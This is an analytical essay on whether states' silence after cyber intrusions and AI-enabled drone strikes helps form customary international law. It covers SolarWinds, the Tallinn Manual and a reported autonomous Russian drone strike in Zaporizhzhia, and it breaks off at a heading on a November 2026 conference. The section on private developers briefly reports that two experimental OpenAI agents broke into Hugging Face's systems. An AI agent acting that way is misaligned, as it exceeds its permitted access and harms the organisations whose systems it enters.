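In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program from the American company SolarWinds, and used it to enter government agencies and companies. SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, including most of the largest American corporations, according to Just Security's *Russia's SolarWinds Operation and International Law*. The updates went out from March, but the operation became known only in December, after the security firm FireEye discovered that someone had stolen its hacking tools. The victims' silence during those nine months is therefore not evidence of what they thought the law was.

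A victim that finds an intrusion then has to connect it with a state. Investigators may trace an attack to a group of hackers but be unable to show that a government directed them. In January 2021 American agencies said only that the SolarWinds hackers were likely Russian in origin, and they did not formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service until April. Such delays matter legally because a state may respond to a breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, only if it can attribute the breach to the state it is acting against. Ney (2020), then general counsel of the US Defense Department, said in *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* that the department commonly could not attribute an operation to a state in the time it had to respond.

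A government that has identified the culprit may still keep quiet, because a convincing accusation could reveal which of the culprit's systems it is watching. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for a destructive hack of Sony Pictures. It published some of its evidence but said it could not share the rest without exposing sources and methods. Governments that could not check the accusation themselves had to take it partly on trust, so they had a good reason to say nothing.

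Finally, the victim has to say that the other state broke the law. After SolarWinds, the United States sanctioned Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services (Just Security 2021), and several other governments joined it in blaming Russia. But the United States did not call the operation illegal. Eichensehr (2022), in *Not Illegal*, thinks it had good reason not to, because on the public facts the operation probably did not violate international law as it stood.

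In October 2018 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of a series of cyber attacks "in flagrant violation of international law", but did not say which rules Russia had broken. A few months earlier its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, had argued that sovereignty did not create a specific rule against cyber operations that fell short of prohibited intervention. The accusation preserved Britain's position against Russia, but would be hard to use as evidence of what any particular rule requires.

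Sander and Hollis (2025), in *State silence and the international law of cyberspace*, use the term "partial silence" for cases where states react in words or deeds without explicitly referring to international law, and argue that international law would benefit from recognising it. The term fits the American response to SolarWinds. Partial silence can be more informative than complete silence, because a government that has publicly accused Russia evidently knew about the operation, had identified its author and was willing to confront Russia. It may have left out the law because it thought the operation lawful, because it was unsure, or because it wanted to remain free to do the same. The government did not put a prohibition on record in any of these cases, though it accepted the operation as lawful only in the first.

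### Eleven operations after the Tallinn Manual

In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Efrony and Shany tested whether states were using the rules in the *Tallinn Manual*, an academic restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations. A group of lawyers prepared the manual at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. The first edition appeared in 2013 and the second in 2017. Efrony and Shany chose eleven operations that took place after the first edition, so governments could have drawn on it.

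"A Rule Book on the Shelf?" found that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn Manual's rules, and that their interest in making the law more certain was uneven. Victims condemned operations and sometimes named a culprit, but they seldom said which rule of international law the culprit had broken.

This selection leaves out every operation that the victim never discovered or chose to keep secret, so it cannot show how often states suffer intrusions in silence. The eleven cases are still a fairly demanding test of whether states use legal language, because the facts were at least partly public and the harm was serious enough to attract attention. If victims seldom made legal claims even then, they probably make them less often after ordinary intrusions. But some may have sent confidential legal protests, and eleven prominent cases are too few to estimate a rate.

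Efrony and Shany also thought that states might come to view the Tallinn rules more favourably as they increasingly needed to respond jointly to cyber attacks. The response to SolarWinds three years later did not support this, since the United States coordinated its accusation with other governments and still made no legal claim. But if Eichensehr is right about the law, SolarWinds was a poor test, because the operation probably did not breach international law.

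When states leave a gap like this, others may fill it. Sander and Hollis call an absence of state action "catalysing" silence when it empowers other forms of regulation, such as voluntary norms, or gives more authority to non-state voices. Some of the Tallinn Manual's influence comes from such a gap. Ney told the military lawyers that such projects could be useful but that only states can make international law. He also described the norms of responsible behaviour that governments have promoted for cyberspace, including one on attacks against critical infrastructure, as important political commitments that are not legally binding. These norms let a victim complain in public without claiming a breach of law, which is useful to diplomats but does little to change custom.

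### The argument from silence

Ney's speech contains the clearest official argument that other states' silence leaves a government free to enter foreign networks. In 2018 the United States had adopted a strategy of "defending forward", which meant disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, often in another country and without that country's consent. Just Security's *The Defense Department's Measured Take on International Law in Cyberspace* called the speech the most significant public statement on the subject by a Trump administration official up to then, because it dealt with the law governing this strategy.

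Ney accepted that international law forbids cyber operations that amount to a use of force, and those that coercively intervene in another state's core functions, for example by tampering with election results. He said the department did not see sufficiently widespread and consistent practice, followed out of a sense of legal obligation, to conclude that custom generally prohibited operations below both thresholds. He acknowledged that states disagreed on this. He added that a great many break-ins to foreign networks had become public and that many governments had not commented on them. In his view, this silence "precludes a conclusion" that states agree on a ban covering every operation of this kind.

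Ney relied only on publicly known intrusions, and he denied only a blanket prohibition, so he left open that some intrusions might be unlawful.

Separately, he argued that no treaty forbids espionage and that states have often practised it, which indicates that no customary rule forbids it either. Department lawyers could therefore ask how closely a proposed military operation resembled spying.

Michael Schmitt, the American lawyer who directed the work on the Tallinn Manual, makes a similar argument about copying data from foreign networks. In a passage that Leiden Security and Global Affairs quotes, he finds it implausible that these commonplace operations violate sovereignty, because the practice is "so thick" and legal condemnation of it "so muted".

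But Schmitt does not share Ney's general doubts about sovereignty. In *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, he and Liis Vihul defend it as a binding rule against Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, who think it is only the principle behind the bans on intervention and force. Corn and Taylor cite espionage, which states may punish under their own law but which international law is widely thought not to forbid. They reason that if entering another state's territory to steal secrets is lawful, sovereignty alone cannot make an intrusion unlawful. Schmitt concludes from the same tolerance of spying only that the rule on sovereignty does not cover the theft of data.

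### What the secrecy of spying explains

The usual reply, which Leiden Security and Global Affairs sets out, is that the International Law Commission's test requires states to be in a position to react, and secret spying leaves them unable to. The spying state normally refuses to confirm or deny its role, so it does not claim a legal right either.

This rebuts any argument based on undiscovered operations, but Ney had excluded those from his. A better objection to both Ney and Schmitt is that the spying state has made no legal claim. The SolarWinds operation became public in December 2020, but Russia denied involvement and did not assert a right to enter foreign networks, so other states could at most have accepted its denial.

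Cyber Law Toolkit's *Cyber espionage against government departments* applies this reasoning to diplomatic and consular correspondence, which is inviolable under international law. States often violate this rule, but it survives because the victim states regularly condemn the spying and the spying states offer no legal justification. This follows the *Nicaragua* judgment, which normally treats a departure from a rule as a breach. Frequent breaches do not show that a rule is missing, so Ney is too quick to infer from frequent spying that no prohibition exists. However, the inviolability of correspondence is well established, whereas lawyers disagree about whether a rule protects other government data.

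#### Unproved or disproved

The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. If no existing rule covers remote intrusions, anyone who says they are unlawful has to show a general practice that states accept as law. Silence does not establish that acceptance, whatever the reason for it. A state that never discovered an intrusion has not accepted a prohibition, and neither has one that kept quiet so that its own spies could do the same. On this view, Ney does not need to show that any state acquiesced, and the secrecy of spying does not excuse those who assert a prohibition from proving it.

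If the existing rule of territorial sovereignty already covers remote intrusions, the spying state is the one that needs an exception. The victims' silence supports that exception only if they knew of a clear legal claim and had reason to answer it. Secret or unacknowledged operations do not meet that test. This objection applies more strongly to Schmitt than to Ney, because Schmitt accepts that sovereignty is a binding rule. He could answer that the rule has never covered this kind of spying, so the spying state needs no exception.

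In *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities*, Pomson argues that lawyers deciding whether an older unwritten rule applies to a cyber activity must examine the practice behind the rule. They must ask whether the earlier cases differ significantly from the cyber activity, and whether states, when they expressed a legal view, meant to accept a rule that would apply to it. He rejects the idea that lawyers can simply interpret an unwritten rule to cover new technology.

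Ney treated physical and virtual intrusion alike when he argued that espionage is not unlawful in itself. They may well differ significantly, since a spy or a reconnaissance aircraft crosses a border and someone who copies files from abroad does not. But if they are alike, it would be selective to count the practice of spying and leave out the protests against spy flights and captured agents.

Silence therefore neither proves nor disproves a general prohibition. Ney's word "precludes" is too strong if it means that silence about incidents outweighs other evidence, because the same governments might state elsewhere that such intrusions are illegal. By March 2020, relatively few had done so in any detail.

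Some governments have come close to endorsing espionage openly. After hackers took the personal records of more than 20 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, James Clapper, the American director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect in June 2015. He said that the United States would not have hesitated given the same opportunity. His remark is stronger evidence than silence that an American official saw nothing unusual in the act, though he did not express a legal opinion.

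*Cyber-Espionage in International Law* argues that cyber espionage is neither prohibited nor authorised, so a state that spies commits no international wrong, but its target is free to resist. On this account, governments stay deliberately silent because the arrangement leaves them free to spy. This seems plausible for the leading cyber powers, but less convincing for countries that are often targets and have little capacity to spy in return, since they gain much less from the arrangement.

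### Position papers

Since about 2018, more governments have explained their view of the law without waiting for an incident. Material from the Council of Europe dates the earliest such statements to 2012 and the clear increase to 2018 or 2019, when other states were repeatedly inviting governments to say how international law applied. By July 2025, Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea had published their positions ahead of the last session of a United Nations working group on the subject, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

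The most widely used collection of national positions is part of the Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database. After its 2025 update it contained the views of 35 states, the African Union and the European Union, according to University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update*. The EU has 27 members and the African Union 55, of which 54 belong to the United Nations, so the two regional statements represent 81 of the UN's 193 members. National positions from other regions add to that number.

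Even close allies of the United States have been slow to publish positions on how international law applies to cyber operations. ComplexDiscovery reports that by early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had their own positions and ten had only the EU declaration of November 2024. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing.

Pomson accepted in 2023 that many of these statements express states' acceptance of rules as law, but he gave several reasons why they had not yet produced custom. One was that most came from Western states, and he knew of no African state with a detailed position. The African Union's common position has since largely answered that point, and it is also the most direct challenge to the argument from silence. It treats cyber espionage against data on servers in a state's territory as a violation of that state's sovereignty, whether or not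 the espionage causes harm. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) also takes the view that harm is not required, and argues that the African Union's statement has made it very difficult to maintain that such spying is not unlawful.

The African Union's members have endorsed the view that such spying violates sovereignty, so a lawyer can no longer fairly treat their silence after an intrusion as agreement that it was lawful. Their statement does not by itself establish the prohibition, because the United States and Britain, which have extensive experience in this field, reject or doubt a rule that broad.

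Pomson's other objections still stand. For example, states disagree about when a wartime cyber operation counts as an "attack", which determines whether the rules protecting civilians from attacks apply.

| What can count as an "attack" | Some of the states that Pomson lists |
|---|---|
| Only operations that cause physical damage, injury or death | Australia, Britain, Denmark, Israel, Peru |
| Also operations that stop cyber infrastructure from working | Ecuador, Guatemala, Italy, Japan, New Zealand |
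| Also other disruption, such as deleting data | France, Germany |

France and Germany would consider an operation that wiped a hospital's records without damaging its computers an attack, but Britain probably would not. Few of the states' statements deal in detail with neutrality or the inviolability of state property.

Governments can also use the same word for different problems. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) contrasts Russia and China, which defend strict national control of digital infrastructure, with the United States and EU members, which support an open global internet. A government that defends "cyber sovereignty" may mainly mean its right to control networks at home. It may not consider every foreign intrusion unlawful, particularly if its own agencies are active abroad.

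ComplexDiscovery's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook* reports a more optimistic view from the academics and officials involved in a 2025 handbook on writing national positions. They argue that even conflicting positions help custom to form gradually, because they show where states agree and where they differ. This is a fair account of the process, but a lawyer who has to state the current law cannot treat a well-documented disagreement as a rule.

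#### Whether general statements can replace protest

A state that publishes a position paper avoids most of the obstacles that prevent victims from protesting. It does not have to detect a particular intrusion, identify who carried it out, expose an intelligence source or accuse an ally. If it states clearly that copying data from its servers without consent violates its sovereignty, that view also covers intrusions it has not yet discovered. Demanding a new protest after every hack would be unreasonable, and the International Law Commission does not require even a persistent objector to react every time.

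However, the statement has to be specific enough to clarify later silence. A government that promises to assess each intrusion by its scale and effects has not said whether it would consider an operation like SolarWinds unlawful, so its silence after such an operation is as ambiguous as it would have been without the paper.

Later conduct can also weaken a clear statement. Suppose a state publishes the strict view and then suffers ten intrusions, all public and attributed to a foreign government. If it responds to each with sanctions but never mentions sovereignty, other states may begin to doubt that it holds that view. If it carries out similar intrusions itself and others find out, they will doubt it more. Neither necessarily cancels the stated view, but a lawyer would have to weigh the statement against the conduct, as with navies that object to a rule requiring permission and then ask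 for permission.

General statements are probably enough to stop others from treating silence as acquiescence, but they are a poor substitute for protest in showing how a rule applies. To show this, at least some governments have to say which rule a known operation broke. They could do so without settling who was responsible. A victim could describe the intrusion and state that it violated a particular rule if a government carried it out. This would put a legal view of a real incident on record, although it would still reveal that the victim had found the intrusion and would not justify countermeasures against anyone.

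## How states have reacted to incidents involving AI

A state that is attacked by drones knows it at once and can often tell from the wreckage who was responsible, so it can protest more easily than the victim of a cyber intrusion. It is much harder to establish whether a person or software chose the target. Other governments need to know this before they can say whether the incident raises a question about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement once activated.

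The main case so far is a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August, *The New York Times* reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without any link to an operator.

### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. As the drone approached, its software was supposed to pick the final target itself from a type of object it had learned to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies these objects as propane tanks and adds that the drone never reached them because it failed to get round a building and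 exploded nearby.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Both armies already use machine vision on a large scale to keep a drone locked on to a target that an operator has picked. In Zaporizhzhia, the software reportedly picked the target. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether this made the weapon fully autonomous, since the operators had chosen the site.

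The Ukrainian specialists had several reasons to think that nobody was steering. The Molniya drones they examined carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wreckage contained Jetson Orin minicomputers, which are made by the American company Nvidia and cost a few hundred dollars. The data on one of them was not encrypted, so the specialists could see stored images of the terrain and read code showing which kinds of targets the system had learned to attack.

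The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no operator was in contact with the drone. They do not show that the software selected a target, because a drone can also use stored images to fly to a spot that someone chose in advance. The main evidence that the software did so is its code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian specialists' description. The drone missed, so its flight does not show whether the software selected a target.

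All of the main evidence comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but the newspaper published no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The two summaries also differ slightly. Meduza reports that the unencrypted computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider refers to modules from other Russian drones. The Ukrainian account is still plausible, particularly because investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July, but a foreign ministry would need access to the parts to confirm it.

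### What governments and officials said

The UN Security Council met to discuss Ukraine on the day the newspaper published its report. According to the UN transcript, *Maintenance of peace and security of Ukraine*, Denmark strongly condemned Russia's attacks on cities and demanded respect for distinction and proportionality, two rules of the law of armed conflict that protect civilians. France and Greece described Russian strikes as indiscriminate. Latvia, Britain and Panama also spoke about harm to civilians. None of the six governments mentioned autonomous targeting.

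The six speakers' statements are good evidence that their governments consider attacks on civilians unlawful. But the statements would apply equally if a human pilot had steered every drone, so they are not evidence of what these governments think about letting software choose a target. Their silence on that question is also weak evidence, because the speakers may not have seen the newspaper's report when they spoke, and their ministries had probably drafted the speeches earlier. China, the United States and Ukraine spoke later in the same meeting, so the six speakers do not represent the whole Council.

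Russia's representative accused Ukraine of terror against civilians and said that Russian precision weapons and attack drones had been striking military facilities. This was a factual claim, and a government that insists its targets were military accepts that attacking civilian ones would have been unlawful. In that respect, the remark supports the existing rule.

A web search found no comment from the Kremlin or Ukraine's foreign ministry on whether the Zaporizhzhia drone was autonomous, though it may have missed one. Four days after the strike, Osmanqizi (2026), in *Russian Recruits Survive Only 10 Days to 3 Weeks, Ukraine Tells UN*, reported that Ukraine had urged its partners to deliver air defences faster, tighten sanctions and support accountability for Russian crimes. Ukraine would have wanted all of this whether a person or a program had chosen the target. Its military officials later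 told the newspaper that the drone was autonomous. Their statement put a factual allegation on the public record but was not a legal protest.

UN officials were more willing to discuss autonomy. At the Council meeting, Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, listed recent attacks without mentioning the petrol station. But Tom Fletcher, its humanitarian chief, said that preserving human judgment in military decisions was becoming more urgent as AI and autonomy entered the fighting. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) renewed a 2023 appeal for a binding treaty. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to the United Nations' *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director, UN Information Service* (2026). When a journalist raised the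 Zaporizhzhia case at that briefing, neither the UN disarmament official nor the ICRC's Laurent Gisel could comment.

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians. Global Issues' *AI* (2026) reports that he also joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. He dated the deaths to the previous month, when the newspaper's report appeared, so he was probably responding to the press coverage.

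Not every such appeal was a reaction to this strike. DW reported a similar call by Türk in June, before the strike. Guterres called for a ban on "killer robots" two days after the strike, according to Semafor, but more than six weeks before the newspaper reported that the drone had been autonomous.

#### People and propane tanks

Gisel told the briefing that there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target human beings. This could be true even if Ukraine's account is entirely correct, because on that account the software was looking for propane tanks and killed three people without targeting them. The Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) blurs the distinction between targeting people and other battlefield uses by reporting that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield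 use. Gisel himself said that some autonomous weapons, such as defensive guns on ships, had long been in use and had caused casualties among combatants.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. A drone that searches for fuel tanks would be banned only if its effects counted as unpredictable. A government's protest against machines that target humans therefore does not clearly cover the Zaporizhzhia drone. Türk's wording, which refers to weapons that take lives without human involvement, comes closer to covering it.

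None of these officials speaks for a state, and their words become evidence of custom mainly when governments endorse or answer them. Databases require even more caution. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) calls the strike one of the first confirmed cases of its kind, but an AI system wrote the entry, and the page carries a warning not to attribute it to the OECD or its member countries.

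### Applying the test for silence

Acquiescence usually requires that another state first make a legal claim, and the search found none from Russia. Using the drone could count as a claim if other states could tell what Russia was asserting. Russia might be asserting that software may choose among objects at a site a person has picked, or, more broadly, that a weapon needs no human supervision after launch. It might also think it needs no special permission, because no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons and only the ordinary rules on attacks apply. Nobody could tell which of these positions a silent government had accepted.

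This is enough to defeat an argument from acquiescence. The other conditions would still matter if Russia later made a claim and argued that states had already accepted it.

Ukraine knew about these weapons first. It says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. The public had a hint on 3 July, when *Guided Bomb Attack on Zaporizhzhia Enterprise, 2 Dead, 17 Injured* (Savić, 2026) mentioned that Russia was deploying AI-enabled attack drones in the region. One line in a report about a bombing is not a reasonable basis for presuming that distant governments knew of the practice. The Security Council received a briefing on Ukraine on 9 July, but the detailed allegation became public only on 24 August.

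Even then, governments knew only of an allegation. The United Nations' *Autonomous weapon controls*, an account of the following day's appeal, still called reports of fully autonomous drones on the battlefield "unconfirmed". A government that doubts the facts has a fair reason to wait, although it could say what the law would be if the reports were true.

Ukraine was most directly affected, but some of its neighbours also had reason to speak. DiCarlo told the Council that Latvia, Moldova and Romania had recently suffered incursions into their airspace. If a drone with no link to an operator crosses a border by mistake, nobody can call it back. Latvia took part in the meeting and complained of Russia's reckless actions against neighbouring countries, but did not raise this risk.

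By early December 2026, five months had passed since the strike and about fifteen weeks since the newspaper's report. Both periods are far shorter than even the two years that may have been enough in the temple case. Frequent and acknowledged strikes of the same kind could shorten the time needed, but a few months of silence about one disputed incident are not enough.

A lawyer therefore cannot use this silence to show that states accept autonomous targeting. The incident also does little to help opponents of these weapons, because whoever asserts a customary prohibition has to prove it, and the states that condemned Russia's attacks did not say that autonomy made any of the attacks unlawful.

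### Whether friendly use gets the same response

Ukraine had reportedly killed people with autonomous drones two years before the strike on Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a 2024 attack in which a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. He thinks these were probably the first such deaths. The Insider quotes Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, as calling Zaporizhzhia the first documented case in which an autonomous Russian drone killed civilians. Both claims can be right, because hers covers only Russian drones and civilian victims.

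The account of Bakhmut relies heavily on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said, meaning everything in the chosen area. He has a commercial interest in making his product sound effective, and he was not stating Ukraine's legal position. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has also said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems that select targets independently in Crimea, which Russia has annexed. Meduza reports no deaths from those tests. The search found no acknowledgement as open as this from Russia, but Meduza does not report that Fedorov claimed a legal right to conduct the tests.

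In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described an earlier possible case. Forces allied with the UN-recognised government had used drones to pursue retreating opponents in 2020. One type was the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which the panel said could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating this way, and the manufacturer said an operator has to approve each attack.

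| | Libya, 2020 | Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported user | Forces allied with the UN-recognised government | Ukraine | Russia |
| Intended targets | Retreating fighters and their convoys | Soldiers in a chosen area | Propane tanks |
| Reported deaths from autonomous use | None established | At least two soldiers | Three civilians |
| Main source | UN panel of experts | Drone maker | Ukrainian officials and specialists |

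If the reports are accurate, the Ukrainian attack went against the UN and ICRC appeal more clearly than the Russian one, because the software used at Bakhmut was searching for people. The Russian attack did more harm to people the law protects. A government could therefore condemn the strike on Zaporizhzhia and say nothing about Bakhmut without applying a double standard, if it believed that soldiers are lawful targets and civilians are not, regardless of how the weapon finds them.

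A fair comparison would need two similar attacks, such as attacks on soldiers by opposing armies, and a government that objected to autonomy in only one. The search found no government that had compared the Russian and Ukrainian incidents or taken a legal position on the autonomous use in Libya, though such statements may exist. Türk noted that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons, and the ban he supports would apply to everyone. But he used the word "horrified" only for the Russian strike, which may reflect the civilian deaths more than any sympathy for Ukraine.

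The available evidence therefore does not show whether states treat friendly and hostile use alike, but they have an incentive to treat them differently. Denmark promised Ukraine further security assistance at the August meeting. If it declared autonomous targeting illegal in itself, it would have to explain why it was supporting an army that was developing the same capability. It would not face that problem if it condemned only attacks on civilians. Ukraine has a similar reason to protest against the attack without mentioning autonomy. If the two states kept silent about autonomy for these reasons, their silence is very weak evidence of acceptance.

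The report on Libya gave governments another way to avoid discussing who or what had chosen the targets. The panel's task was to find out who had broken the arms embargo, so a state could respond only about arms shipments.

### Private developers

*It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) describes how, in 2026, two experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No state claimed a right to do this, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject, and their silence cannot help establish what states may do.

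The position would change if a government had directed the intrusion, adopted it as its own or defended it to other states as lawful. A government's response to a private incident can also count as its own practice. If many states required developers to prevent such intrusions, and said that international law obliged them to impose this requirement, this might in time support a customary duty to control private AI testing.

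Statements by companies that supply armies also do not express any state's view of autonomous weapons. Nvidia, for example, denied selling its modules in Russia and said it could not track every device that resellers passed on. That response is relevant to export controls.

### How routine practice sets norms

Companies and armed forces may still influence what governments later consider normal. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that norms on the use of force emerge not only from public debate but also from how armed forces design, buy and operate weapons, and train people to use them. She uses "norm" to mean a shared understanding of what is appropriate, which need not be a legal rule.

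Bode's main example is air defence. For decades, armed forces have used systems that can detect incoming missiles or aircraft and fire at them with little human involvement. A person usually supervises, but may have only seconds to decide and little basis for questioning the system's output. Bode argues that as such systems became routine, armed forces came to regard this reduced role as adequate human control, without a public debate about whether it was. Gisel's remark about guns on ships fits this account, since he treated them as long-established weapons even though they select their own targets.

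Unlike custom, the norms that Bode describes can grow out of secret programmes and technical decisions that nobody has justified in legal terms. An engineer who decides how long an operator has to cancel an attack may help shape such a norm, but has no direct role in making custom.

Her account also covers weapons that work as their users expect. The study of incidents tends to miss these because Reisman looked for the working rules behind dramatic events, and such weapons may never cause an event that governments discuss. Mélanie Régimbal, the UN disarmament official at the August briefing, had a similar concern when she urged states to set boundaries before harmful practices became entrenched.

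Routine use has many possible explanations, which weakens the argument. A navy may automate its defences because missiles are fast, and still believe that a human should approve every attack on a person. It is also hard to say when a habit has become a norm, or how many armed forces have to share it. Customary law has the same difficulty, but it also requires that states accept a practice as law, so a lawyer must at least look for evidence beyond the habit.

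Routine practice can affect the law even without creating a new customary rule. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to check their targets, and what counts as feasible depends partly on what armed forces can do. If they come to rely on software for the final check, a government may later argue that a human check is no longer feasible when fighting is fast or communications are heavily jammed. It would then be applying the old rule with a weaker standard of human control, and other states might not notice anything to protest.

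## What silence by leading AI states would do to proposed red lines

Governments could decide how much human control over AI to require before routine practice establishes a standard. Campaigners want them to do this by agreeing on red lines, which are proposed international prohibitions on specific AI behaviours or uses. To coincide with the UN General Assembly in September 2025, The Future Society, a policy non-profit, and its partners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to coordinate on enforceable limits.

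That December, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss where to draw the red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sorts their ideas into seven areas, including autonomous weapons, cyber attacks, control of critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. One proposal would ban AI systems that, while in use, update their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and another would ban hidden communication between AI systems.

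Some of the experts worked for governments, but they spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed, so a lawyer cannot treat them as any state's legal view. The Future Society expects monitoring of AI incidents to supply evidence for defining and enforcing red lines. An incident helps form customary law only if governments respond to it in legal terms, and the most important responses would come from the few states able to cross the line. The effect of their silence depends on whether the red line is a new prohibition, an old rule applied to new technology, or a limit that some state openly claims it may ignore.

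### A new prohibition: AI and nuclear launch

Suppose campaigners want customary international law to require a human decision before any launch of a nuclear weapon. No state has publicly said that it lets software make that decision, which seems to help the campaigners' case. But this practice is abstention, so they would also need evidence of why states abstain.

If the nuclear-armed states said nothing, that evidence would be missing. Judge Iwasawa's presumption of legal duty in the 2023 seabed case would not replace it, because the presumption covers only restraint that goes against a state's own interests. A government that fears an accidental war has a strong interest in keeping software out of the launch decision, whether or not the law requires it.

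States without nuclear weapons cannot supply the missing practice, because they have no launch decision to keep under human control. They can still accept or reject the rule, and they have a strong interest in it as possible victims. But a rule about nuclear launch that no nuclear-armed state accepted could hardly count as general, given the weight lawyers attach to specially affected states. Silence by the leading states alone would therefore probably keep the prohibition from becoming custom.

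Several of these states have openly objected to a text on the subject. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on AI in the systems that command nuclear forces. The operative text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that voted against it, including Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. These are six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons or are generally believed to have them. China, which also has nuclear weapons, did not vote against the resolution.

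A state can vote against the resolution without claiming that a machine may launch a missile. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised, at a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The three Western governments may have objected to another paragraph of the resolution, or to the Assembly making any demands about their command systems.

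These commitments are statements of policy, and none describes human control as a legal duty. A lawyer can therefore show apparently uniform practice and repeated promises, but not acceptance as law by the states most involved. A single statement by any of these governments that international law requires what it has promised would do more to establish the rule than further years of quiet compliance.

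### An existing rule: autonomous weapons and civilians

Attacking civilians with an autonomous weapon is already unlawful. The UN General Assembly affirmed in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that international law applies to these weapons. It added that any weapon that armed forces cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law "must not be used".

If such a weapon kills civilians unlawfully and the leading AI states say nothing, the prohibition remains in force, but their silence leaves open what the rule requires of people who use software to choose targets.

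Suppose an army releases a drone to search ten square kilometres for military trucks, and the drone destroys an ambulance. One government says the operators broke the law because nobody could check the target before the attack. Another says they took all feasible precautions because the software had made fewer mistakes in testing than human pilots. If every other government only expresses regret for the deaths, either reading of the law remains possible. The Security Council speeches after the strike on Zaporizhzhia left the question open in the same way.

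The uncertainty probably benefits the states that have the technology, because they can train and equip their forces on the more permissive reading while nobody has ruled it out. After twenty similar attacks, there would be a good deal of military practice, all of it supporting that reading. But a single party to the treaties that protect civilians should be able to stop it from becoming their agreed meaning by clearly and persistently objecting. Objecting is therefore unusually effective for the effort involved. A government only has to say which precautions the law requires when software selects the target, and it can do so without deciding who was to blame for the incident.

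### A claimed permission: weapons that choose human targets

Silence is most dangerous to a red line when a state crosses it openly and claims the law allows it. Suppose a government announces that its drones may find and kill enemy soldiers within a chosen area without a person approving each target. It publishes the policy, reports its attacks and repeats the same legal argument for ten years. Other states would then know about the practice and exactly what they would be accepting by staying silent, two conditions that have been missing from AI incidents so far.

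They would also have reason to respond. The enemy state clearly would, and perhaps its neighbours would too. Azaria's point about states that join Security Council debates may also apply to talks on autonomous weapons, though this is an inference, as no court has extended it to such talks. If it does apply, a government that attends the talks every year could hardly explain why it had ignored the claim there.

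The effect of the silence depends on the existing law. If the law already requires a person to approve each target, the government is claiming an exception, and widespread silence could help to establish it. If no such requirement exists, the government needs no new permission, but its open practice would still make a later ban harder to prove because it would be contrary practice by a specially affected state. The government could also cite its repeated statements to claim an exemption as a persistent objector.

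The other leading AI states would have little incentive to protest, because a right that one of them established would be available to them all. Their silence would be strategic and so poor evidence of agreement, but they would probably not say so later, since they would want the right to exist. Objecting would be left to countries that lack the weapons and might one day face them.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

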